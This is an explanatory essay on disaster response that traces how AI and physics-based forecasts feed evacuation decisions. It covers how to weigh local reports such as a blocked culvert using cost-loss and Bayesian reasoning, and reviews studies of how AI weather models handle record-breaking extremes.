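# AI forecasts, local knowledge and human authority in disaster response

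## How a forecast becomes an emergency decision

Disaster forecasting uses measurements and computer models to estimate where and when a dangerous event will occur, how severe it will be and whom it will harm. Authorities rely on these estimates when they warn the public, evacuate a district or send aid. For decades nearly all weather forecasts came from physics-based models, which compute the weather from equations of motion, heat and moisture. Forecasters now also make daily use of AI models, which have learned from past weather data how the atmosphere changes. The National Hurricane Center, the US office that forecasts Atlantic hurricanes, began using a Google DeepMind model to help make its official forecasts in 2025, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*. Other AI systems predict floods or identify damaged buildings in satellite images.

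None of these models includes everything that matters in an emergency. Some of what is missing may be local knowledge, which is what people in a place know about its land, hazards, people and current conditions from observation, experience or tradition. This knowledge can fill a gap in a model's data, but it can also be wrong, and there may not be time to collect it during a flood. Officials therefore have to settle when to supplement a forecast with local knowledge and who decides when the two conflict.

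Information from a rain gauge passes through several offices before anyone orders an evacuation, and each office can add information or lose it. This section uses an imaginary town on a river in central Texas as an example.

### From rainfall to a river forecast

The town's river forecast comes from the West Gulf River Forecast Center, a regional office of the National Weather Service, the US public weather agency. According to the center's *River Forecast Timeline*, the day starts at 6:30 in the morning, when staff combine radar estimates of rainfall with rain gauge readings and check the result for errors. Floods tend to damage the instruments that measure them, and if a river gauge fails, the center may substitute a level simulated by its own model. It will also consider an observer's estimate if the local weather office passes one on, according to the National Weather Service's *River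 Forecast Center Operations* (2021). A person watching the river therefore already has an official, though indirect, way to inform the forecast.

At 7:15 the forecasters add predicted rain to the river forecast. They take a national rainfall forecast, which draws on several weather models, and adjust it for the region. The window of future rain they include depends on the weather and on their confidence, and ranges from 6 to 48 hours according to the National Weather Service's *A Brief Overview of the NWS Precipitation and River Forecasting*. The agency has found that its partners and the public may assume that a river forecast includes all the rain from an approaching storm, when it leaves out any rain beyond that window. A mayor could mistake the predicted peak for the worst case when it doesn't account for a downpour expected the following night. The agency tells its centers to lengthen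 the window when they think moderate or worse flooding is likely.

A river model then turns the rain into a water level. West Gulf River Forecast Center's *Making a River Forecast* describes the steps: estimate the average rain over each basin, calculate how much runs off, add the water arriving from upstream, and convert the total flow into a stage, the height of the river at a given point. The total also includes snowmelt, groundwater and reservoir releases, and measured rain replaces forecast rain as the storm goes on. Between 8 and 9 o'clock, the forecasters review the output, adjust it where their knowledge of the area gives them reason to, and release the official forecast, the one a public agency issues after its forecasters have weighed the models. Such adjustments are routine, but the forecasters work in a regional office and may never have visited the town.

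The cycle repeats every six hours and normally pauses between 10 at night and 6 in the morning, unless heavy rain requires longer hours. Small creeks can rise much faster than that, so forecasters use flash flood guidance for them. This is an estimate of how much rain in a given period would make small streams overflow, given how wet the ground already is. Forecasters compare it with the rain that is falling or about to fall.

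### Two ways to compute the weather

The rainfall forecast in this chain may come from either type of weather model. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes, each with values for wind, temperature, pressure and moisture. A computer uses equations to calculate how every box will change over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation from the new state. With ten-minute steps, a ten-day forecast takes 1,440 rounds, so weather agencies need supercomputers.

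An AI weather model learns from past weather instead of using physics equations. Developers train a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers arranged in layers, on decades of weather records. The network predicts the next state of the atmosphere from the present one, a training program measures the error and adjusts the numbers, and the process repeats until the errors stop shrinking. Most of the heavy computing happens during training. To make a forecast, the computer only has to apply the finished network. Each application typically moves the forecast forward by six hours or more, so a ten-day forecast takes forty or fewer. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by European science academies for the European Commission, reports that for some events AI models match or beat physics-based ones with far less delay.

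Both types of forecast depend on observations for their starting point. Satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations supply the measurements, and an agency merges them with a recent short forecast to fill in areas without instruments. AI models usually start from the same merged data, and their faster computing does not improve that data where instruments are sparse.

Small errors at the start of a forecast grow as it runs, so forecasters use an ensemble of many forecasts for the same period, made with slight differences to show the range of possible outcomes. If the town's river overflows in 15 of 50 runs, forecasters have a rough estimate of a 30 per cent chance of flooding, whereas a single run would show only "flood" or "no flood". AI reduces the computing needed for large ensembles. But the runs differ only in what the ensemble's makers chose to vary. If the river model assumes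 that a broken drain still works, all 50 runs share that mistake, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

Forecasters also combine different models. SAPEA recommends this because AI models can fail on events unlike any in the records they were trained on, while physics-based models often handle new conditions better. Recent AI work on rare tropical cyclones has narrowed that difference. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist, told KJZZ that meteorologists don't know why an AI model gets a forecast right or wrong. This makes it harder for a forecaster to correct the model for unusual local conditions.

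### From water level to harm

A forecast of how high a river will rise is not enough to justify moving people. *WMO Guidelines on Multi-hazard Impact-based Forecast and Warning Services* (Fleming, Rogers and colleagues, 2015), written for the World Meteorological Organization, separates the hazard (here, the flood) from exposure (the people and property in its path) and vulnerability (how easily they are harmed). A house on a floodplain is exposed, but it may not be very vulnerable if its owner has raised it on piers. The guidelines write risk as the "union" of the three, which is an odd symbol to choose because their own text requires all three to be present. If nothing is in a flood's path, the guidelines recognise no disaster risk.

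For the river town, a forecast of the hazard alone might read "60 mm of rain by midnight". Adding vulnerability gives "flooding may close low roads". Adding exposure gives something like "water will cut off the care home on Mill Street by nine this evening". This last type of forecast requires a record of where the care home is and which road serves it, and weather agencies often lack such records. Fleming and colleagues expect that in many countries the civil protection agency and its partners, rather than the weather service, will have to make it.

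A map of a hazard's consequences can look quite different from a map of the hazard itself. When the UK's Met Office modelled the risk that a storm in October 2013 would overturn vehicles, the roads at greatest risk were not where the strongest winds were expected.

Shanghai had the same problem that month, when Tropical Cyclone Fitow brought the city its heaviest 18-hour rainfall since 1961. The weather service issued accurate warnings as the rain crossed fixed thresholds, an orange warning at 5:36 a.m. and a red one at 7:38. It was the first day of work and school after a national holiday. Many commuters had already set out and were trapped in gridlock, and the public asked why the warnings had come so late. The warnings were on time under the agency's rules, which considered rainfall but not the rush hour. A forecaster who took the return to work and school into account could have warned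 earlier, but with a higher chance of a false alarm.

Typhoon Haiyan struck the Philippines a month later, again after accurate warnings of wind and rain. The authorities had counted 6,201 dead by the following January, many of them killed by the storm surge, the sea water that a storm drives ashore. Fleming and colleagues think better knowledge of the surge risk would probably have led to earlier and wider evacuations. Their judgement is plausible, but they made it after the event and offer no comparison that could test it.

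### Warnings, evacuation orders and the public

In the river town, the local weather office now has to decide what to publish. It issues a flood watch while the forecast is still uncertain and a flood warning once forecasters have significant certainty. Its public graph may show the river passing flood stage, the height at which damage begins, when neither a watch nor a warning is in force. According to the National Weather Service, this usually means the forecast is very uncertain. A resident could easily think the lack of a warning means there is little danger.

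Civil authorities usually hold the power to order people to leave, and a flood warning alone does not oblige anyone to go. In Florida, county emergency officials normally make the decision, according to WPTV's *What factors lead to hurricane evacuation orders in Palm Beach County*. State of Rhode Island's *How Evacuation Decisions Are Made* describes local officials who decide after conference calls with the state and the Weather Service. Forecasters contribute to the decision and then relay it. The Weather Service's local statements include "evacuation decisions made by local officials" beside the details of the weather, according to National Hurricane Center's *Local Products for Beryl*. People can confuse evacuation notices with weather warnings, which are separate. In Chino Hills, California, an "evacuation warning" is advice to prepare, especially for those with pets or livestock, while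 an "evacuation order" is "a lawful command to leave", according to City of Chino Hills' *Evacuations*.

Officials ordering an evacuation have to work backwards from the expected time of the event. For hurricanes, the State of Rhode Island lists among the factors the time people in surge zones and mobile homes need to get out before winds reach 39 miles an hour, the hours of daylight, and the time the news media need to spread the word. These all favour an early decision. But a longer lead time, the interval between a forecast or warning and the event, means a less certain forecast. Waiting for a better one raises the danger of a miss, a harmful event without a warning. Officials therefore have to work out much of the decision before a storm forms. Craig Fugate, a former head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, said in Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *The science that goes into emergency evacuation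 orders* (2023) that these decisions rest on work that agencies do outside the hurricane season.

Residents make the last decision. The National Weather Service's main goal is for people to protect themselves in time, and it wants them to receive consistent messages from several trusted sources. The process can still fail at this stage. The National Academies' *Risk Communication and Decision Making in Communities* (2024) includes one speaker's observation that Hurricane Ian drowned or fatally injured more people inside evacuation zones than any Florida hurricane since 1935. That comparison alone does not show how many of them refused to leave and how many received the order late or not at all, and the timing of the orders was in dispute a week after the storm.

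### What people on the ground can add

At each of these steps, someone in the town may know something that would change the result. Observations of current conditions go out of date fastest, such as when a driver finds water over a low road or a farmer notices fallen trees jammed under the bridge upstream. Gauges take readings only at fixed points, and the river model doesn't include the jam. This is one reason the Austin/San Antonio weather office invites flood reports by telephone, e-mail and online chat.

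Knowledge of terrain and infrastructure lasts longer. A road crew may know that one culvert, a pipe that carries a stream under a road, clogs in every heavy storm and sends water down a street that the flood map shows as dry. Weather models also miss local details. Mount Washington Observatory's *The Art of the Game* explains that they smooth out mountains and often make them too low, so forecasters supplement the models with their own experience of the area.

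Knowing residents' needs and habits can help identify who is at risk. A district nurse can name the houses where someone cannot walk to a car, and a shopkeeper knows which weekend the riverside campsite fills up. SAPEA similarly notes that a satellite image may show the extent of a flood but not how many people it has cut off from safe drinking water.

Local knowledge also includes inherited memory and the signs that people have learned to read. Older families may have a story of a flood, before anyone installed a gauge, when the river left its bed and ran through where the school now stands. A model whose records begin with the gauge has no data on that flood. Elsewhere, people watch animals, plants or the colour of the water for signs of what is coming. Indigenous knowledge, the local knowledge that an Indigenous people holds and passes on as part of its culture, often includes such memory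 and signs, along with close observation of the land. Only a comparison with later events can show whether a particular sign predicts anything.

Recording the facts can close some of these gaps. A survey can add the culvert to the river model, and a register can add people without cars to a forecast of consequences. SAPEA doubts that sensors alone can capture tacit knowledge of local vulnerabilities, but it expects AI to learn differences such as those between paved districts and rural floodplains. The case for asking people is strongest where conditions have changed since the data were last updated, because last year's survey won't show tonight's jam under the bridge.

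### Automation bias and the human role

A resident's report affects a decision only if the official who receives it is willing to weigh it against the forecast. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to do nothing when the system gives no warning, despite evidence that the system is wrong. A duty officer shows this bias by doing nothing after three calls about water in a street because the flood map is blank there, or by evacuating a dry district because of the map alone, despite good evidence that the map is wrong. SAPEA quotes an older definition by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who described automation in such cases as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The opposite error is algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust or avoid a system's decisions, often after it has made a mistake. An officer who remembers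 last month's false alarm may disregard a map that is right.

How much either error matters depends on the officer's role. Suppose the town has a flood siren. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, so the siren sounds only when the officer presses a button. With a human on the loop, software sounds the siren when the river passes a trigger, a threshold agreed in advance, and the officer can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the gauge sets off the siren and nobody has a routine part in the decision, though someone can usually still switch the system off.

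Approval protects the town only if the officer can understand and question the recommendation. Supervision requires her to notice in time that something has gone wrong. Automatic action avoids the delay of finding an officer at three in the morning, but gives her no chance to catch a faulty gauge. A town can also use different arrangements for different tasks, such as letting software sound the siren but leaving the evacuation order to an official. It is still unclear which level of control suits which task, and SAPEA has found no evidence yet that settles the question for crisis management.

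## Decision theory on adding local judgement to a forecast

Somebody has to decide how likely a flood must be before the town's siren sounds, whether an officer or software sounds it. Weather forecasters have had a simple method for this, the cost-loss rule, since the early twentieth century. The same calculation shows when a phone call from the riverbank should change the decision.

### The cost-loss rule

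Suppose that protection costs C each time the town acts, whether or not a flood follows. If the town does nothing and the flood comes, it loses L. When the probability of a flood is q, doing nothing costs qL on average and acting costs C, so acting is cheaper when

q > C/L.

The town should act when the probability of harm exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. Richardson gives this derivation in *Predictability and economic value*, assuming that protection prevents the whole loss. If sandbags would prevent only half the loss, the cost should be divided by that half. In the river town, protection costs 3 and prevents a loss of 10, so the threshold is 30%.

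Other users have different thresholds. Richardson lists estimates of 12.5% for gritting winter roads and 2 to 5% for protecting orchards, so a single yes-or-no forecast can't suit everyone. For five-day rain forecasts, he found that such a forecast had no value to users with thresholds below about 20% or above 60%, who would have done as well by always acting or never acting. Probabilities from an ensemble helped a much wider range of users.

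The rule needs calibrated probabilities. For example, floods should follow about 20% of the forecasts that give a 20% chance. Probabilities taken from raw counts of ensemble runs may not be calibrated. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* (Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, 2016) found that the counts for rainfall in Devon, England, were unreliable and that warnings based on them led to higher losses.

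### Deaths, trust and other things the rule leaves out

Richardson points out that the simple rule assumes users can put every consequence into numbers and care only about their average expense over the long run. Both assumptions are harder to defend for evacuation. Moving a care home at night may kill a frail resident, and the town can include that death in C only if it is willing to put deaths and money on one scale. Even then, the total won't show that the people who die in the move may not be the ones the flood would have killed. And a town that floods badly once in a generation may not last long enough for its expenses to average out.

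The issuer and the recipient of a warning also face different losses. Economou and colleagues found that a Met Office warning tool issued fewer high-level warnings than a system based on a typical user's losses. They concluded that the Met Office tool may not suit risk-averse people. They consider the choice of losses the hardest and most important part of designing a warning system, and want agencies to open that choice to outside scrutiny.

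False alarms do further harm if people who fled a flood that never came stay at home next time. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) adds this effect to the rule by letting compliance fall as the warning threshold falls. Its simplest version assumes that every forecast probability from 0 to 100% is equally common and that the share of people who obey equals the threshold, so a town that warns at 30% moves only 30% of its residents. Under these assumptions, the formula gives the river town a best threshold of about 62%, roughly twice what the standard rule gives.

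That is a large change to base on an invented compliance curve, and Roulston and Smith say the real curve is poorly understood. They also tried a version in which confident forecasts are rare and the public is very intolerant of false alarms, which is probably closer to severe weather. In that version, raising the threshold reduced expected costs by less than 5% when protection was cheap. Economou and colleagues cite an argument that false alarms don't have to destroy trust if people understand why they happened.

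### A report about a blocked culvert

If everyone obeys warnings, the town's threshold stays at 30%. One evening the model gives a 20% chance of flooding, so the siren stays silent. Then a watcher calls to say that branches have blocked a culvert. The weight his call should get depends on how much more often such calls come before floods than on other days.

Suppose a reliable model gives a 20% chance of a flood on each of 100 evenings, and 20 of them end in a flood. If the watcher calls on 80% of the evenings that end in a flood and 20% of the others, he calls before 16 floods and on 16 dry evenings. Half of his calls precede a flood, so a call raises the probability to 50% and the town should act.

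A more excitable watcher might call on 80% of flood evenings and 60% of dry ones. He would also call before 16 floods, but on 48 dry evenings too, so the probability of a flood after his call is 16 in 64, or 25%, and the town should still wait. A third watcher might only repeat the forecast he heard on the radio. The broadcast was the same on all 100 evenings, so he is no more likely to call before a flood than on a dry evening, and the probability stays at 20% however sure he sounds.

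Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the same answers by multiplying odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. The first watcher's calls are four times as common on flood days as on other days, so a call from that watcher multiplies the odds by four, making them even. To raise a 20% chance to the town's threshold, a report has to be about 1.7 times as common on flood days as on other days.

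On the same counts, if the town ignores all calls, it suffers 20 unprotected floods and loses 200. If it acts on the first watcher's calls, it pays for protection on 32 evenings and is unprotected in four floods, at a total cost of 136. Acting on the excitable watcher's calls would cost 232, so the town would do better to ignore him.

Few towns could supply both of these percentages. People remember a call that came before a flood, but they have little reason to record one when no flood followed. A town may therefore know that calls came before 80% of floods, but not whether they also came on 20% or 60% of the evenings without one, and the decision depends on that second figure.

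### Counting the same evidence twice

The percentages also have to come from evenings with the same forecast. Over a whole year, calls about the culvert may seem to predict floods very well because heavy rain both moves branches and fills rivers. The model already accounts for the rain, so the only new information in the calls is that the culvert is blocked.

Suppose a second caller is as accurate as the first watcher, has seen the culvert herself, and makes mistakes unrelated to his. Her call then raises the probability from 50% to 80%. If she is only repeating what he told her, the probability should stay at 50%. An officer can often find out which by asking what she saw and when.

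Experts can make this mistake too. When several forecasters share a piece of information, the average of their forecasts gives it too much weight, according to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024). AI weather models that learned from the same records may also share errors, much as the runs of one ensemble do. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a person who receives advice from an AI system. The effect of the advice depends partly on what it adds to what she already knows. The danger is "correlation neglect", a term in the paper's subtitle that means treating overlapping sources as if they were separate.

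### Meehl's broken leg

The best-known argument for overruling a statistical model comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl. In 1954 he imagined a model that predicts whether people will go to the cinema. However accurate the model is on average, anyone who learns that a particular person has just broken a leg should expect him to stay at home. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) repeats the example and adds that the model must not already include the fact, because correcting for it would then count it twice.

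Meehl also warned that people find too many such exceptions. His example is persuasive because a broken leg is easy to verify, absent from the formula and almost decisive. A culvert that someone has seen blocked comes fairly close to meeting all three conditions. An officer's feeling that "this storm is different" may meet none of them, though the officer can find it just as compelling.

If a yes-or-no forecast is right 80% of the time, an official who reverses it at random will be wrong in four out of five reversals. To reduce errors, she has to pick cases where the forecast is wrong more than half the time. She can do that when she knows a decisive fact that the forecast didn't take into account (a "broken leg"), but probably not when she only has a hunch.

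People may also give too little weight to a real exception. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* hypothesizes that people blend their own prediction with the algorithm's in fixed proportions, whether or not they have valuable information that the algorithm lacks. An officer who did this would adjust the forecast too much for a hunch and too little for a blocked culvert. Experiments on automated advice test how people actually behave.

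### Averaging the model and the manager

An experienced person's judgement can improve a forecast even when nobody can name the fact the model is missing. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, studied five business forecasting situations and found that combining model and manager always beat using either alone. On average, the combination's R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for, was 0.09 higher than that of the better of the two, a 16% improvement. They proposed a simple rule of giving model and manager equal weight. Their cases included buyers' predictions of demand for clothes in a catalogue, according to *Effective Judgmental Forecasting in the Context of Fashion Products*.

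Averaging can help even when the manager is the worse forecaster. If the model predicts 6 sales too few and the manager 10 too many, their average is only 2 too many. *Averaging Model Forecasts and Expert Forecasts* examines why the method can work although experts tend to be biased. It splits the expert's forecast into a part that an equation could reproduce and a part that comes from intuition. Only the intuitive part could add information that a good enough equation would miss.

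Giving the forecast and the local judgement equal weight is a poor rule for a specific observation, such as the one at the culvert. An official should instead use Bayes' rule, or at least ask how often such observations have come before a flood. If the starting probability of a flood is 20%, and two independent watchers' reports would each raise it to 50%, the two reports together raise it to 80%, while averaging them gives only 50%. Similarly, if a model gives a 90% chance that a man will go to the cinema, but he has just broken his leg, the probability falls to 0%, and averaging the two figures would wrongly give 45%. Averaging suits vague judgements about quantities such as sales, where errors in opposite directions can cancel.

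### Testing whether people add information

Testing local judgement by comparing its accuracy with the model's can mislead. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an outcome depends on two variables, X and U, plus chance. The algorithm uses X precisely but has no data on U, while the expert sees both but treats each as simply high or low. Her predictions may be less accurate than the algorithm's and still contain information about U that no algorithm could extract from X.

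They therefore test whether human judgement still predicts the outcome among cases for which the algorithm has the same, or nearly the same, recorded inputs. They pair these cases and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the two human judgements. They repeat this many times. If the person knows nothing beyond the inputs, the swapped judgements should fit the outcomes about as well as the real ones. If swapping nearly always makes the fit worse, the person has probably used information that the algorithm lacks.

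Alur and colleagues tried this on 3,617 emergency-room patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors admitted 86% of them, and 55% of the doctors' decisions proved correct. A rule that admitted everyone who scored above 1 on a standard nine-item risk score was right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the serious cases, against the doctors' 99%. Even so, the doctors evidently knew something that the score left out. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have increased the errors in 42 pairs and reduced them in only two. The doctors may have considered whether a patient took blood thinners, which the score does not include.

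Most of the 1,000 pairs showed no difference either way, so the result is strong evidence that the extra information exists but only weak evidence of how much it is worth. The test also does not show how a hospital should combine a doctor's judgement with the score. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) addresses this problem by using human input to separate cases that no algorithm practical for the task can effectively tell apart. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) describes a method based on the same principle that adds human feedback only where it improves the prediction.

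For the river town, the test would take all the evenings when the model gave 20% and compare how often it flooded when a watcher called and when he didn't. The first watcher would pass easily, with floods on 50% of the evenings when he called and 6% of the others. With enough evenings, the excitable watcher would pass too, with floods on 25% of the evenings when he called and 11% of the others. His information is real, but it should never change the decision on these evenings because both of his figures are below the 30% threshold. A neighbour whose threshold is 15% should listen to him, because one figure is above that threshold and the other is below it.

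The main obstacle is collecting enough evenings. A town that has five a year would need twenty years to reach a sample of 100, and the model will change in that time. Towns could pool their records, but this risks mixing good watchers with bad ones.

Acting on a judgement can also change the outcome used to test it. If a crew cleared the culvert after the call, for example, they could prevent the flood that would have proved the watcher right. Alur and colleagues leave out such cases. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to the actions of college advisers by checking whether an adviser's choices predict students' later results after allowing for the recorded data. A positive result suggests that advisers could be using knowledge outside the records to choose whom to help, but does not by itself show that they chose well.

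### Reports that can raise an alert but never lower it

A cautious town might let local reports raise an alert but never cancel one. The rule keeps every alert the model would have given and adds some. Compared with the model alone, it can only reduce misses and increase false alarms.

Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, supplies a formula that shows whether the exchange is worthwhile. The average loss per occasion is

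sL − s(L − C)H + (1 − s)CF,

where s is the frequency of floods, H is the share of floods that had an alert, and F is the share of dry occasions that had one. Each extra flood caught saves L − C, and each extra false alarm costs C. For the river town these are 7 and 3, so the rule pays only if it adds fewer than two and a third false alarms for every extra flood it catches. The first watcher adds one. The excitable watcher adds three.

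The refusal to cancel has a price of its own. Add to the 100 evenings at 20% another 100 on which the model gives 40% and sounds the alert. Forty of these end in a flood. If the first watcher is as accurate as before, an evening without a call now carries a risk of only 14%, and the cost-loss rule would cancel the alert. Over all 200 evenings the results are:

| Rule | Floods missed | False alarms | Total cost |
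|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model alone | 20 | 60 | 500 |
| Reports can only raise an alert | 4 | 76 | 436 |
| Reports can raise or cancel an alert | 12 | 28 | 348 |

The raise-only rule misses the fewest floods, so a town that fears deaths more than expense may prefer it. Stephenson's work gives this preference some support. In his example of a hazard that occurs one day in 30, the average loss was lowest with false alarms on 8% of the safe days, but the risk of very large total losses was lowest with false alarms on 23% of them. Still, a town that considers a missed flood worse than a loss of 10 can raise L instead. This lowers the threshold for all evidence, and the town can still take account of evidence that a flood is less likely.

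A better argument for the one-way rule is that reassuring reports may be less trustworthy than alarming ones. A watcher's silence is reassuring only if he was at the culvert and his telephone worked. A campsite owner with a full site has a reason to say that the river looks fine. A reassuring sign can bring a 40% forecast down to the threshold only if it is at most about two-thirds as common before floods as on dry evenings, and the town may not have the records to establish this.

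The rule is reversed for the excitable watcher. He calls so often that a call from him doesn't justify raising an alert when the risk is 20%, but his silence lowers a 40% risk to 25%, which is low enough to cancel an alert. If the town lets his calls raise alerts and ignores his silence, its total cost is 532, which is higher than if it used the model alone.

The number of people who can raise the alert also matters. If ten watchers each independently call on 20% of dry evenings, at least one will call on 89% of those evenings. Requiring two callers lowers this only to 62%.

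## Tests of AI models on past weather and floods

The river town's calculations assumed that the model's probabilities were reliable. Researchers check this by starting a model from the conditions on a past date and comparing its forecast with what happened next. AI weather models usually do well in these tests. It is less clear how well they forecast weather more extreme than anything in their training data, and wrong forecasts of such weather can do the most harm.

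### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested this across the world's land outside Antarctica. They used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model and divides the globe into cells up to about 28 km wide. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017, the period that supplied nearly all the models' training data. They counted anything beyond those limits in a test year as a record.

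The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is for one cell at one time, so a single heatwave can produce many. A mild January afternoon counts as a heat record if no earlier January reading in that cell was as warm. Even so, only about one in 1,100 of the temperatures checked that year was a heat record, so a model's average score is a poor measure of how well it forecasts them.

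Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models (Google DeepMind's GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Fudan University's Fuxi) with HRES, the single high-resolution forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Many meteorologists consider HRES the leading physics-based model. Over all of 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models had smaller wind errors at nearly all lead times.

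The ranking reversed for record heat, cold and wind, with HRES making smaller errors than every AI model at almost all lead times. Its advantage was largest in short forecasts and shrank beyond five days. The 2018 results showed the same pattern.

The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to how far an event exceeded the previous record. They forecast hot records too cool and cold records too warm, as if their predictions had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES's error on cold records stayed nearly constant, and it only slightly underestimated large heat and wind records. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to a physics-based model's equations, which apply to any temperature, while an AI model has no examples beyond its training range to learn from.

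### The forecaster's dilemma

Testing forecasts only on cases where something extreme happened can reward bad forecasts. Suppose a town's temperature each day is equally likely to be 36 or 42 degrees. Forecasting 39 every day gives the smallest average squared error. But if a researcher scores only the extreme days, when the temperature reached 42, that forecast is always three degrees too low. Forecasting 42 every day gets a perfect score, despite being six degrees too high on half of all days. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, because forecasters who are tested this way have an incentive to exaggerate.

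Zhang and colleagues checked in several ways whether a model was catching more records only because it predicted extremes too often. They reported errors over all days, which would have exposed a model that constantly predicted extremes. They also compared precision, the share of predicted records that occurred, with recall, the share of actual records that the model predicted. At the same recall, HRES had better precision than GraphCast, so HRES did not catch more records simply by raising more false alarms.

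Finally, they selected cases by forecast instead of outcome, using only those where both HRES and a version of GraphCast adapted for daily use predicted a record. HRES was again more accurate. This check avoids the dilemma, but it covers far fewer cases and excludes every record that either model missed.

### Replies with newer AI models

All the AI models in that test gave a single forecast. Developers often train such models to minimise squared error, which pushes their forecasts towards an average, like the 39 degrees in the example. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it can reach 42. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the test did not compare like with like. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond the record* that even a perfect forecast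 of the average would fall further short as records were broken by larger margins.

This objection may explain much of the AI models' bias, but it does not fully explain why HRES did better. In the example, a model that forecast 36 or 42 at random would be right on half of the 42-degree days and six degrees wrong on the rest. Its root-mean-square error, the measure that Zhang and colleagues used, would be 4.2 degrees on those days, against 3 for the steady forecast of 39. To do better on record days, HRES must either have better information about which days will be extreme or tend to forecast extremes in general. Either could explain why Wessel and colleagues found that HRES exceeded the average of ECMWF's ensemble on more than 80% of heat records, when a random run from the same ensemble would do so about half the time.

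The choice of reference data can also affect the results. Zhang and colleagues followed common practice by scoring the main AI models against ERA5, but HRES against ECMWF's own estimate of the weather at the start of each forecast. When they used ECMWF's estimate to identify the records of 2020, the number of wind records rose from 53,345 to 338,235. They also scored the adapted versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the same reference as HRES, and HRES was still more accurate on records. But when Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined single forecasts for 2020, they found that changing only the reference could reverse the ranking.

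Comparing ensembles is more useful for a warning service because they give probabilities. Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same history, and said in a talk in May 2026 that the evaluation of such forecasts was still under way. In tests on the weather of 2022, since reported in the two replies, AI ensembles did better on heat records than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

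Wessel and colleagues tested two Google models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2. They also included a version of ECMWF's ensemble with a standard statistical correction, since most weather services adjust raw output before using it. One of their examples is London on 19 July 2022, when the temperature at midday was higher than in any run of the physics-based ensemble from three and a half days earlier. Over the year, the heat records divided as follows:

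| Ensemble | Records hotter than every run | Records forecast for every 100 that occurred |
|---|---:|---:|
| ECMWF, uncorrected | 39–45% | 68 |
| ECMWF, corrected | 9–16% | 139 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | about 105 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 103 |

The middle column gives the range across lead times, and the last column converts the ratios reported for three-day forecasts. The correction removed most of the complete misses, but the corrected forecasts predicted records too often. The AI ensembles had about as few complete misses, with almost no overprediction. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if a record occurred, 0 if not). For records at three days, WeatherNext 2 improved on the uncorrected ensemble's score by 24%, while the correction alone improved it by 14%. Wessel and colleagues counted false alarms as well as misses, and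 measurements from weather stations confirmed their results.

Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on record heat, cold and wind. The AI ensembles did better for heat and cold at almost every lead time from two to ten days, and their advantage for heat grew when records were broken by wider margins. For wind, their advantage shrank with larger records and longer lead times. Part of the advantage for heat came from the physics-based ensemble forecasting large records too often. Wessel and colleagues, however, found that it forecast records too rarely. The two groups used different references and grids, which may explain the disagreement.

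These results supersede Zhang and colleagues' prediction about AI ensembles, at least for temperature. But they cover only one year, and none of the three tests included rainfall. Zhang and colleagues left it out because ERA5's rainfall data have large regional errors. An official in the river town therefore can't use these tests to judge a forecast of record rain.

### When several AI models agree

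Zhang and colleagues also found that the AI models' predictions of records were correlated. They conclude that the models tend to fail on the same events, perhaps because they share training data. The correlation alone is weak evidence of shared failures, since accurate models would also agree. But the models' shared tendency to underestimate records also supports the conclusion.

An official who relies on agreement among AI models may therefore be counting the same evidence twice. A physics-based model is more likely to make different mistakes from the AI models, even when it is less accurate on average. Zhang and colleagues recommend running both types side by side. An observation from outside the models, such as a thermometer reading already above the forecast, can add more information than another AI model.

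### Cyclones stronger than any in the training data

Weather that breaks a record in one place may be ordinary somewhere else, so a model's training data may still include similar weather. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether a model could forecast cyclones stronger than any in its training data. They trained one version of Nvidia's FourCastNet on all the weather from 1979 to 2015 and another on the same data with cyclones of category 3 or above removed. Both forecast ordinary weather about equally well, but the second could not accurately forecast category 5 storms, the strongest class.

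They then removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin. This version had some skill with category 5 storms in that basin, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. GraphCast also predicted the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024 well, and Zhang and colleagues mention similarity to past extremes in other regions as a possible reason. People therefore have less reason to doubt an AI forecast of an event that is new to their region if similar events have happened elsewhere. They still have some reason, because the models underestimated the heat records in Zhang and colleagues' test, even though most of those temperatures were presumably routine in hotter places.

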